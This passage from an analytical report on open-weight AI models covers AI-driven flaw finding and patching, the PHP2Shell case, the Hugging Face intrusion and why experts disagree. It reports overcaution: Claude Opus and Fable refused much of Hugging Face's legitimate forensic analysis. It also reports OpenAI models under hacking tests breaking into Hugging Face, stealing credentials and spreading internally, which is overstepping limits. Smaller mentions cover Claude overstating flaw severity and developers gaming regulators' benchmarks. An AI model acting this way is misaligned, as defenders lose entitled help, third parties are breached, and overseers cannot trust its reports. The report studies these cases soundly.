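The framework leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. Tse and colleagues recommend weighing the model's abilities, its likely attackers, the places where people will use it and society's defences together, instead of setting a separate test for each. This is sensible, since a model that is good at designing viruses is less dangerous where DNA companies screen their orders. But it also means two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer in a hurry could probably justify rating its model green. Testing also has limits. Zhang quotes the machine-learning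 professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

Tse and colleagues accept that if a developer publishes a model and later concludes that it belongs in the red zone, others have to respond. Hosting sites can remove the files, and cloud companies can check who their customers are. Marks in the weights may help investigators identify a copy, although a determined user can remove them. The developer can still warn potential targets, but how much that helps depends on how quickly they can strengthen their defences.

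## Whether wide access gets software patched before it is attacked

Once anyone can download a model that is good at hacking, the best protection for most organisations is to fix the software it could attack. Supporters of open weights think flaws get fixed sooner if every defender has a capable model. AISI thinks defenders do better if they have the best closed models for a few months before attackers get anything similar. Both arguments depend on how long it takes to patch the affected machines after a flaw is discovered.

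### From discovery to installation

Suppose a model reads the code of a popular web server and detects that an unusually long request can overwrite part of the server's memory. Somebody has to reproduce the flaw and check that an attacker could reach it. They then report it privately to the server's maintainers, who may warn the biggest hosting companies and agree on a date for making it public. The maintainers write a fix and test whether it breaks anything. Finally, every owner of an affected server has to install the fix.

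Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that people who find a software flaw conventionally wait 90 days before publishing it. If a patch comes out within that time, they wait until about 45 days after the patch, which gives owners time to update.

| Stage | What AI speeds up | What still takes people time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Searching large amounts of code | Choosing what to search and how |
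| Verification | Reproducing flaws and grouping duplicates | Weeding out false alarms and judging severity |
| Coordination | Drafting reports | Agreeing on a date and keeping the secret |
| Fix | Drafting and testing patches | Choosing a repair that doesn't break other software |
| Installation | Finding machines that need the patch | Testing the update and restarting systems, which some owners never do |

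Attackers can skip most of these stages. They need only one flaw that works, and they don't have to coordinate with the software's maintainers or avoid crashing servers. If AI speeds up discovery much more than the other stages, attackers may benefit more at first, unless defenders start earlier. In the long run defenders should benefit too, because developers can use the same models to catch flaws before release.

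### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing. In April 2026 it offered its Mythos Preview model to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software, but not to the public. Within weeks the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

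Mozilla has engineers who can change Firefox themselves. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on a few busy volunteers, and progress there was much slower. These were its figures for high- and critical-severity flaws on 22 May:

| Step | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated as high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Turned out to be real | 1,587 |
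| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

(The 530 include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked.)

The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust claims they couldn't check. Withholding details of unfixed flaws is normal, but it makes the results hard to judge. Few flaws had been patched partly because many of the reports were only weeks old, and partly because there were too few people to do the work. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

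About five months after the launch, the backlog was still large. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger at that point. Anthropic's models had produced 26,153 findings of all severities, but only 2,736 were in the ledger. The ledger listed 202 of those as fixed and 2,096 as reported but not yet fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches, which Garrity couldn't reconcile with the ledger. Either count of fixes is less than a fifth of the roughly 2,300 flaws the ledger listed as fixed or waiting for a fix.

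Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also calculates that maintainers had fixed only 0.8% of all the findings. This is true but makes the maintainers look slower than they were, because most of the findings had not yet been verified, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about.

Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim that about 91% of the findings it checks are real, because the ledger contains more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. But the 247 withdrawn and duplicate findings make up 9% of the ledger, roughly what Anthropic's figure would predict. The real error rate will depend on how the 2,096 unresolved reports are resolved. The evidence that Claude overstates the severity of flaws is better. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

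Repairs went much faster when the people who found the flaws also controlled the code. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that it sold publicly, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributed the speed largely to companies fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers.

This is some of the best evidence for wide access, since most private code belongs to organisations that will never be Glasswing partners. Opus 4.7 is a closed model, though, and wasn't Anthropic's best at hacking. So the result supports giving many defenders good models, but it doesn't show that they need open or frontier ones.

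### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, tested every stage of this process. Under certain conditions, the pair, known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

Two years earlier, the security company Quarkslab had spent 57 days auditing PHP. Mihail Kirov, one of the auditors, explains in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* that the team found two problems in the same part of the code and reported one as a way to crash servers. He later retested the old software and found that three changes separated his crash from the more serious problem: a three-character change to the input, 923 characters of filler, and a server set-up that the audit hadn't covered.

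While fixing one of Quarkslab's findings in 2024, a PHP developer noticed signs of the deeper flaw. Nobody could turn it into a working attack, and every proposed repair had drawbacks, such as breaking older programs or creating new ways to overload a server. The security team needed consensus to make decisions and couldn't reach it. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure" and attributes it to this process and a lack of resources.

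Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme gave open-source projects access to hacking models it otherwise restricted. The security company Calif began auditing PHP through the programme on 30 July and reported a way to take over servers on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to attack it two weeks later. If three teams could find the same flaw within weeks, a criminal group with similar tools might have too.

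The maintainers released the patches on 21 October, ten weeks after Calif's report. The repair involved about 200 files and more than 10,000 lines of new code, according to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026). The PHP Foundation uses AI to check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person still makes every decision and works on every patch. Since July, its security team had also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

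Large hosting companies received the fixes early so that they could protect many websites at once. The secrecy broke down just before the public release, when the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, and another company published software containing the fix. Someone may have known about the flaws even earlier. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's finding that an attacker tried to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the patch. The target was a honeypot, a decoy computer that researchers use to observe attacks, and Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker had learned about the flaws.

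*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP, but most of the attempts seem to have failed. Tsai cites researchers at the security company Dream, who found traces of an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken over 25 servers, some of them in an environment linked to the US government. That is serious for the victims, but 25 is tiny compared with the number of websites that use PHP.

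By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) credits the coordinated release with preventing many break-ins, but also thinks defenders were lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. According to one explanation that Tsai records, an attack had to reach the same slot on a server twice, and the traffic on a busy website kept changing the order of the slots. We can't tell how much good coordination limited the break-ins and how much this technical accident did. It would be risky to assume that the next flaw will be as hard to exploit.

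The repair wasn't finished in October either. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, and that one of these fixes completed an earlier PHP2Shell patch. Another PHP flaw became public two days after the October release and still had no patch on the morning of 19 November, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026). For almost four weeks, attackers could read about the flaw while owners had no official fix to install.

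Both sides of the open-weight debate can cite this case. The models used to expose the danger were closed, and restricted access gave defenders ten weeks to prepare. But the PHP Foundation had already scanned PHP with Mythos earlier in the year, and the full danger became clear only with the August reports from other teams, so more teams with more models may well find more flaws. Neither kind of access would have settled the two-year argument about how to fix this flaw, though proof of a working attack evidently helped.

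### How many systems stay exposed

A published patch protects only the systems whose owners install it. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw, the maintainers release a patch that same day, and owners patch half of the still-exposed systems every three months. After *t* months, the exposed share is 0.5^(*t*/3). AISI estimated that in July the best open-weight model trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. About 40% of systems would still be exposed after four months, and about 20% after seven.

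So if criminals have to wait for an open-weight model before they can exploit the flaw, a seven-month lag leaves them half as many targets as a four-month lag does. But these assumptions favor defenders. Some systems never get patched, perhaps because the manufacturer has gone out of business or the owner doesn't know they exist. Maintainers also need time to write the fix, as PHP's did.

| Assumptions (invented) | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months |
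|---|---|---|
| Patch available at once; owners patch half of what remains every 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| The same, but 10% of systems never get patched | 46% | 28% |
| The same 10%, and the patch takes 2 months to write | 67% | 38% |
| The same 10% and 2 months, but owners patch half of what remains every month | 33% | 13% |

Faster installation makes a bigger difference here than a longer lag. With a two-month wait for the patch, owners who halve the exposed share every month leave 33% exposed after four months, while slower owners still have 38% exposed after seven months.

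Each extra month of delay also protects fewer systems than the month before, and it doesn't help those that will never get a patch. Their owners have to disconnect them, replace them, or protect them some other way. The example therefore supports a delay of several months much better than it supports keeping a model private forever. New flaws complicate this somewhat, because a closed model will keep finding them and the patching has to start again each time.

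The example also ignores a shortcut for attackers. Once the maintainers publish a patch, anyone can compare the old and new code to work out where the flaw was. Criminals may be able to do this with a model that could never have found the flaw by itself. Some attackers can therefore start almost immediately after a patch is published, so the lag between open and closed models gives owners less protection than the table suggests.

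Not everyone should install every patch within the hour, because an update can stop other programs from working. This risk is one reason the PHP team took so long to choose a repair. If a hospital installs an untested update on its appointment system and the system fails, patients suffer even if no criminal was ever interested in it. According to *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026), government agencies and media organisations were among those that took websites offline on 21 October while they prepared to update. This was probably sensible for many of them, but visitors lost access to websites that nobody had hacked.

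Hospitals can reduce the disruption from updates by testing them on a copy of the system, installing them on a few machines first, and keeping a way to undo them. AI can help with the testing. Someone still has to decide whether an hour without appointments is worse than another day of vulnerability to attack, and most small organisations have nobody whose job this is.

### Early access for some or access for everyone

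Glasswing and open weights help defenders in different ways. Glasswing gave its partners a powerful model months before most attackers could have obtained a similar one. When a partner such as Mozilla fixes its product, everyone who uses the product benefits. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the programme later grew by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Its members are still a tiny fraction of the organisations that write software, and a company outside the programme has to rely on weaker models or on others to examine its code.

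Publishing the weights would give all those companies access, but it would also remove the defenders' head start. That is a strong reason to give defenders access first when a model is much better at finding flaws than anything already public.

Whether a head start works depends on how defenders use it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights appeared in November, about seven months after Glasswing began, and AISI had found the model comparable to Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. This suggests that much of the head start was over, although attacking networks isn't quite the same skill as finding flaws in code. By then the partners had fixed a lot of their own software, but many open-source maintainers probably still had a long queue of flaws to fix.

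In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic says it plans to shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches deployed. This is the right priority. Most of the web uses PHP, yet Whittaker describes the PHP foundation as starved of cash while the big technology companies that rely on PHP fail to pay their share. Hiring two more PHP developers might do more for web security than giving another thousand people a model that finds PHP flaws.

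### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Defenders also need AI when a patch comes too late or an attacker uses a flaw that nobody knew about. The best-documented example is the attack on Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July 2026.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the intruder ran code on one machine by uploading a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's processing software. It collected passwords and other credentials, then spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. It reached a limited set of internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had altered any public models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which it was testing for hacking ability.

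Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring picked up signs of the attack but gave the alerts too low a priority, so nobody connected them while the attack was under way, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes, even at a weekend. Better alerts might have limited the damage more than a better model would have.

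The investigators then had to work out what the intruder had done in about 17,600 actions, far too many to check by hand. They wanted AI models to read the attack commands, decode the hidden programs and list every credential the intruder had touched. They first tried Claude Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The models' safeguards treated taking apart an attack program much like launching one.

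So the team ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The attack data and the credentials in it never left the company's systems.

People drew strong conclusions from this. David Sacks said the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security", and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that open models are the fastest way to equip every defender (both quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, worries that limits meant to make people safer may be making them less safe. Hugging Face was more careful in its own disclosure, writing that the episode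 was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so some scepticism is reasonable, but other defenders have had the same trouble. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said he still used the older Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis. Hugging Face's case is good evidence that investigators need a capable model that won't refuse them.

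The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence that defenders need a model as good as the attacker's. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models, but it still helped investigators understand an attack by some of the strongest models. Reading the records of an attack is presumably easier than carrying one out. Stopping an attack in progress, or finding the flaw before the attacker does, may require a better model, but the case provides little evidence about that.

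### Whether trusted access could meet the same need

The closed developers' answer is to relax safeguards for people they have checked. After the attack, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and urged other defenders to apply. By May, Anthropic had already started a Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals do legitimate work without certain safeguards. If Hugging Face had already had suitable access, it might not have needed GLM-5.2 to get around the refusals.

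A company under attack can't wait for approval, but it can't quickly buy hardware and set up a private model either. Both have to be arranged in advance, and Hugging Face itself advises defenders to have a private model "vetted and ready before an incident". For a small hospital, filling in an application is much easier than running GLM-5.2. The hospital might not even need to apply, because many organisations hire outside specialists after a break-in, and those specialists could hold the approval.

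Trusted access is a weaker answer to concerns about privacy and control. An approved customer still has to send the attack records to the provider, including any working passwords in them. The customer can also lose access to the model suddenly, as Anthropic's customers did in June. An organisation that can't accept these risks has good reason to keep a private model, even if it uses a better hosted one most of the time.

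Defenders can therefore have both trusted access to the strongest models and private copies of somewhat weaker ones, as Hugging Face now does. Its experience is a strong argument against taking models like GLM-5.2 away from defenders, but a much weaker argument for publishing a model that can break into well-secured networks, since the investigators didn't need one that dangerous.

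## Why the same evidence leads to different judgements

People drew very different lessons from the intrusion at Hugging Face, and much of the dispute over open weights follows the same pattern. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the controversy partly to poor evidence and confused concepts, which research can improve. They also attribute it to philosophical disagreements that are entangled with people's incentives, and they doubt anyone will ever fully resolve these.

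People usually explain the disagreement by pointing to professional experience, public duties, exposure to losses, time horizons, the burden of proof or money. Each explanation fits some cases but not others.

### What surveys and the NTIA consultation show

No published study seems to have asked technologists and regulators the same question about open weights, so the nearest substitutes are separate surveys of each group. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers who had recently published AI papers. *Open-source AI* (Stack Overflow, 2025) reports the views of users of the company's question-and-answer site for programmers. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 specialists, 87% of whom work or have worked for the US government.

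| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers | Whether "advanced AI models should be open-source" | Most agreed |
| Stack Overflow, March 2025 | Over 1,000 developers and other technologists | Whether open-source AI is a security risk | 44% yes, 48% no |
| Stack Overflow, March 2025 | The same people | Whether it serves the public's best interest | 86% yes |
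| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, April–July 2026 | 42 cybersecurity specialists | Whether AI will favour attackers or defenders in the near term | 57% said attackers |

The evidence in this table is too limited to show that technologists like open weights and officials fear them. The officials' headline answers are about AI in general, and many officials might have said the same about closed models. O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left "open-source" undefined, so some researchers may have been thinking of published code or training data. Only about 5% of the people they invited completed the survey, and 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The survey closed almost two years before Anthropic announced Mythos.

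If everyone answered both Stack Overflow questions, at least 30% must have said that open-source AI is a security risk and also that it serves the public's best interest, since 44% and 86% add up to 130%. Companies seem to have similar mixed feelings. In a survey for McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, more than three quarters of technology leaders and developers expected to use more open-source AI, despite concerns about its security.

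Surveys of security professionals mostly cover AI in general. *CISOs see AI as opportunity amid cyber threat fears* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 73% of 300 senior executives saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk for cybersecurity. Someone could hold that view and still want to keep the models that are best at hacking private.

The other large body of opinion comes from the 332 written comments that NTIA says it received in the consultation before its 2024 report. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, gave all of them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. He writes in Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support* that Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus each estimated that about 80% broadly favoured open models. His own impression was closer to 70%, and he didn't have time to check the estimates by hand. Almost all the organisations that wanted bans or severe restrictions were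 nonprofits focused on AI safety.

This is decent evidence that support for openness was broad in 2024, since the supporters ranged from the US Chamber of Commerce to the American Civil Liberties Union. It is much weaker evidence of what share of any profession agreed, because people choose whether to respond to a consultation. Ball himself had submitted a comment in favour of openness. The 80% also includes many people who wanted the most capable models to be closed at first and opened later, which is close to what some advocates of caution now propose.

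### Experience and public duty

People who investigate computer break-ins see defenders without good tools, while people who plan for epidemics see how slowly vaccines arrive, so the two groups would naturally judge open weights differently.

Some evidence supports this. In the national security survey, 25 specialists answered questions about biological and chemical weapons, and 70% of them said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within three years. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was surprised that they agreed so much. Hopkins hears less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have worked in laboratories.

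Perhaps laboratory workers know how often experiments fail, while security officials know more about what terrorists and hostile governments will attempt. But this comparison is weak evidence because it is between 25 questionnaires and one person's conversations.

Experience may also make people more ambivalent. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. But experience can't explain why people in the same line of work disagree. Developers surveyed by Stack Overflow split almost evenly on whether open-source AI is a security risk. OpenAI and Anthropic employ people with very similar backgrounds, yet OpenAI signed the July letter and Anthropic didn't.

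Public duty may be a better explanation. The public will blame officials for a disaster they failed to prevent, but will rarely notice a benefit they delayed. That would encourage caution, and it fits the July 2026 warning about open-weight models from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose job is to look for dangers.

This explanation doesn't fit the White House, which left open-weight models out of its review framework a few weeks later. The difference is probably that the White House is also responsible for economic growth and competition with China, while AISI can concentrate on security. But if so, we can predict very little about officials' decisions from the fact that they serve the public. Even a purely military body might favour openness. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* points out that the US Army's smartphones, the Navy's warships and the Space Force's missile-warning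 satellites run on systems derived from Linux, the best-known open-source operating system.

Officials also get much of their information from the companies they oversee. Respondents to the national security survey complained that the government can't test AI systems independently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) quotes one who described a "dependence on industry voices". Officials with the same duties could therefore reach different conclusions if different companies briefed them.

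### Who bears the loss, and when

Developers and regulators can both overlook losses that fall on someone else. A developer gains users and goodwill by publishing a model, but if someone uses it in an attack, the victim may be a stranger. An agency can avoid blame by blocking the model, though a hospital may then go without a useful tool.

If this were the main explanation, people who support openness should resist being held responsible for the results. But two thirds of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues agreed that the creators of AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world impacts. Since most of the sample also wanted advanced models to be open source, some people must have held both views. (Most of them were academics, who may not have expected to be the ones held responsible.)

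It is also often unclear which policy would protect the people most likely to suffer. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which funded the national security survey, worries about water companies, rural power suppliers and local governments that can't afford good defences. They are easy targets for a criminal with an open-weight model, but they are also unlikely to be among the first to get access to a restricted closed model.

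How soon people expect much more powerful AI could affect their judgement, because those who expect it soon have less reason to be reassured by the weaknesses of current models. Among the AI researchers, 51% thought artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, was inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% compared with 1%). But they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, which is the opposite of what we would expect if this explanation were right. This is an imperfect test, since believing that something is inevitable is not the same as believing it is near.

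Even people who worry mainly about long-term risks can find reasons to publish a model's weights, and it isn't obvious whether doing so would reduce those risks overall. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* weighs the harm a capable open model might do against its help in preventing an AI takeover. Researchers outside the big companies can use the weights for safety work, and the public may become more aware of what AI can do. But outsiders might also use the model to speed up AI progress in general, which the essay describes as probably harmful on balance.

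### The burden of proof

The July letter calls for protections tied to demonstrated harm. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on "rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety". When the evidence is poor, these two rules lead to opposite results even if both sides agree on the facts.

In 2024 the NTIA found the evidence insufficient to establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate (quoted in Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI*). Under the letter's standard, this finding means that governments should leave developers alone, but under Özcan and colleagues' standard, it means that the developer of a highly capable model hasn't yet justified publishing it.

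Ball argues that the burden should fall on people who want restrictions, because enforcing them would require "a staggering level of government control" over how people use computers. He also cites the broad support in the consultation. The first argument is stronger, since popularity doesn't make a model less dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) rejects any commitment to publish regardless of risk, because nobody can reverse a release. It calls for independent testing of suspect models and says that publishing a model that could create weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible.

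The burden of proof explains more of the dispute than the previous explanations do, but not all of it. If it did, people would agree once they were told to assume that a model is dangerous. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) mentions a poll in which AI experts split over banning future open-source models "that can be used to create weapons of mass destruction". The poll is weak evidence, because "can be used" could mean anything from providing a complete recipe to helping with a spreadsheet. Still, some opponents of a ban may have accepted the danger but doubted that a ban would work.

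People can also support the same policy despite starting from opposite presumptions. For example, Amodei and the guest essay in AI Frontiers both support testing models before release.

### Commercial interest

The simplest explanation is financial interest, and it often fits. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on. Replit, a coding company that builds on other developers' models, benefits from cheap ones. Both signed the letter, while Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not.

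But Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* notes that OpenAI and Google depend on the same closed-model business as Anthropic, and both signed. In June, a prediction based only on what each company mainly sold would probably have been right about Nvidia and Anthropic but wrong about OpenAI and Google. The 2024 consultation would have been even more surprising on that basis, because none of the three closed developers supported restrictions on open models.

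The explanation is easy to revise afterwards. Google also has a cloud business that can host open models, and Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have feared government control over releases more than Chinese competitors. These motives are plausible, but if OpenAI had refused to sign, we would have attributed that to its closed models, so the theory would have fitted either decision. The same problem arises with the White House framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that leaving open models out could help their developers by sparing them a review, or hurt them if customers prefer models that appear to have government approval.

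Public positions may also differ from what companies do in private. According to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised against them. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power.

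This is some reason to doubt that OpenAI's signature proves what the company wanted, although OpenAI told the newspaper that both open and closed models have a role. "Restrictions" could also mean several things, including the limits on chip exports and distillation that Anthropic openly supports. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, but that doesn't make its reporting wrong.

Companies' commercial interests are a better guide to which arguments they publicise than to whether those arguments are true. Nvidia, for example, would profit from open models whether or not the models help hospitals. Commercial interests also can't explain why independent people disagree. The safety nonprofits that asked for restrictions in 2024 and the civil-liberties groups that defended openness weren't selling models.

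### A release with invented numbers

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model. Everyone agrees that publication would bring a benefit of 10 units and carries a small chance of a disaster that would do 1,000 units of harm. The units could stand for money, lives or some mixture. Everyone also agrees that the developer should publish if the benefit exceeds the expected harm, which is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the harm it would do.

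One adviser estimates the probability at 0.5%, so the expected loss is 5 and publishing has a net benefit of 5. Another estimates it at 2%, so the expected loss is 20 and publishing would leave the world 10 units worse off. Their estimates fall on either side of the 1% break-even point, so two careful people with the same values and the same method give opposite advice.

Their disagreement about probability matters only if the benefit of publication is between 5 and 20 units, because the decision then depends on which estimate is right. If the benefit were 25, both would publish, and if it were 4, neither would.

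Experience is slow to settle the disagreement. Suppose ten similar models have been released without a disaster. The chance of this was about 95% if each release carried a 0.5% risk, and about 82% if each carried a 2% risk, so the clean record favours the lower estimate only slightly. About 200 releases would have to pass without a disaster before the record was 20 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one. If the higher estimate were correct, those 200 releases would cause four disasters on average. Models also keep improving, so the first release is weak evidence about the risk of the two-hundredth.

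Real experts disagree more than these two advisers do. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked their respondents how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people before 2050. About a quarter (26%) put it at 10% or higher, while most put it lower. The question covered all AI, not open-weight models specifically, but the answers give an idea of how far apart informed people can be on a question that nobody can answer by counting past cases.

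People are also unlikely to agree on a single threshold for acceptable risk. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the benefits of AI leadership, 35% of respondents set the limit below 1%, and 12% set it at 20% or higher. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a figure. Two people could agree that a release carries a 2% risk and still disagree about whether to go ahead, perhaps because one of them thinks a disaster should count for more than its expected loss.

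### When a test is worth the delay

The two advisers can delay their choice. Suppose a test can determine whether the true risk is 0.5% or 2%, and each month of delay reduces the benefit of publishing by half a unit. A cautious official thinks the two figures are equally likely. An optimistic developer thinks there's an 80% chance that the risk is 0.5%.

| Choice | Expected value to the official | Expected value to the developer |
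|---|---|---|
| Publish now | −2.5 | +2 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 |
| Test for 2 months, then decide | +2 | +3.2 |
| Test for 7 months, then decide | +0.75 | +1.2 |

Without a test, the official would keep the model private and the developer would publish it. But both do best with a two-month test. If it shows the lower risk, they publish for a net gain of 4, because the benefit has fallen to 9 and the expected loss is 5. If it shows the higher risk, they keep the weights private and lose nothing more. The official thinks the lower-risk result has a 50% chance, so the test is worth 2 by the official's estimate. The developer puts the chance at 80%, which raises the test's value to 3.2.

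Waiting makes sense here because the developer can't undo publication. If it could recall every copy, it could publish at once, run the test while people used the model, and withdraw the weights after a bad result. It would risk a disaster only during those two months.

Delay still has drawbacks, so the developer in the example would wait up to five months for the test but would rather publish without it than wait longer. The official would wait up to ten months. If the test takes seven months, they disagree again about whether to wait, solely because they differ on how likely the higher risk is.

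The example assumes a perfect test. Suppose instead that the test always passes the safer model but also passes the more dangerous one half the time. The official now thinks a model that passes still has a 1% risk on average, so publishing it is worth nothing, even before counting any delay. A weak test can therefore be useless to someone who was already worried. Developers may also learn to pass tests without making their models safer. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* that companies could game the benchmarks that regulators use.

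A test is also a waste of time if no result would change the decision. This could be because the developer is determined to publish, because the official would never allow publication, or because a rival is about to publish an equally dangerous model, in which case waiting prevents little of the possible harm. Delay does much more harm if criminals are already exploiting flaws that the model could help fix.

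Developers can reduce the drawbacks of delaying a release by offering some access in the meantime, through the kind of staged release that NTIA's *Policy Approaches* lists as an option. Hospitals could then use the model through a hosted service before anyone could download it, but those that need a private copy would still have to wait.

In 2024, Ball wrote that open models trailed the best closed ones by 12 to 18 months, which he considered a reasonable delay that no government had to impose. It gave everyone at least a year to see what people did with a closed model before they could download an equally good one. AISI measured a much shorter lag in hacking ability in 2026, but testers can still use those months to study closed models with similar abilities, which leaves them less to learn when an open developer is ready to publish.
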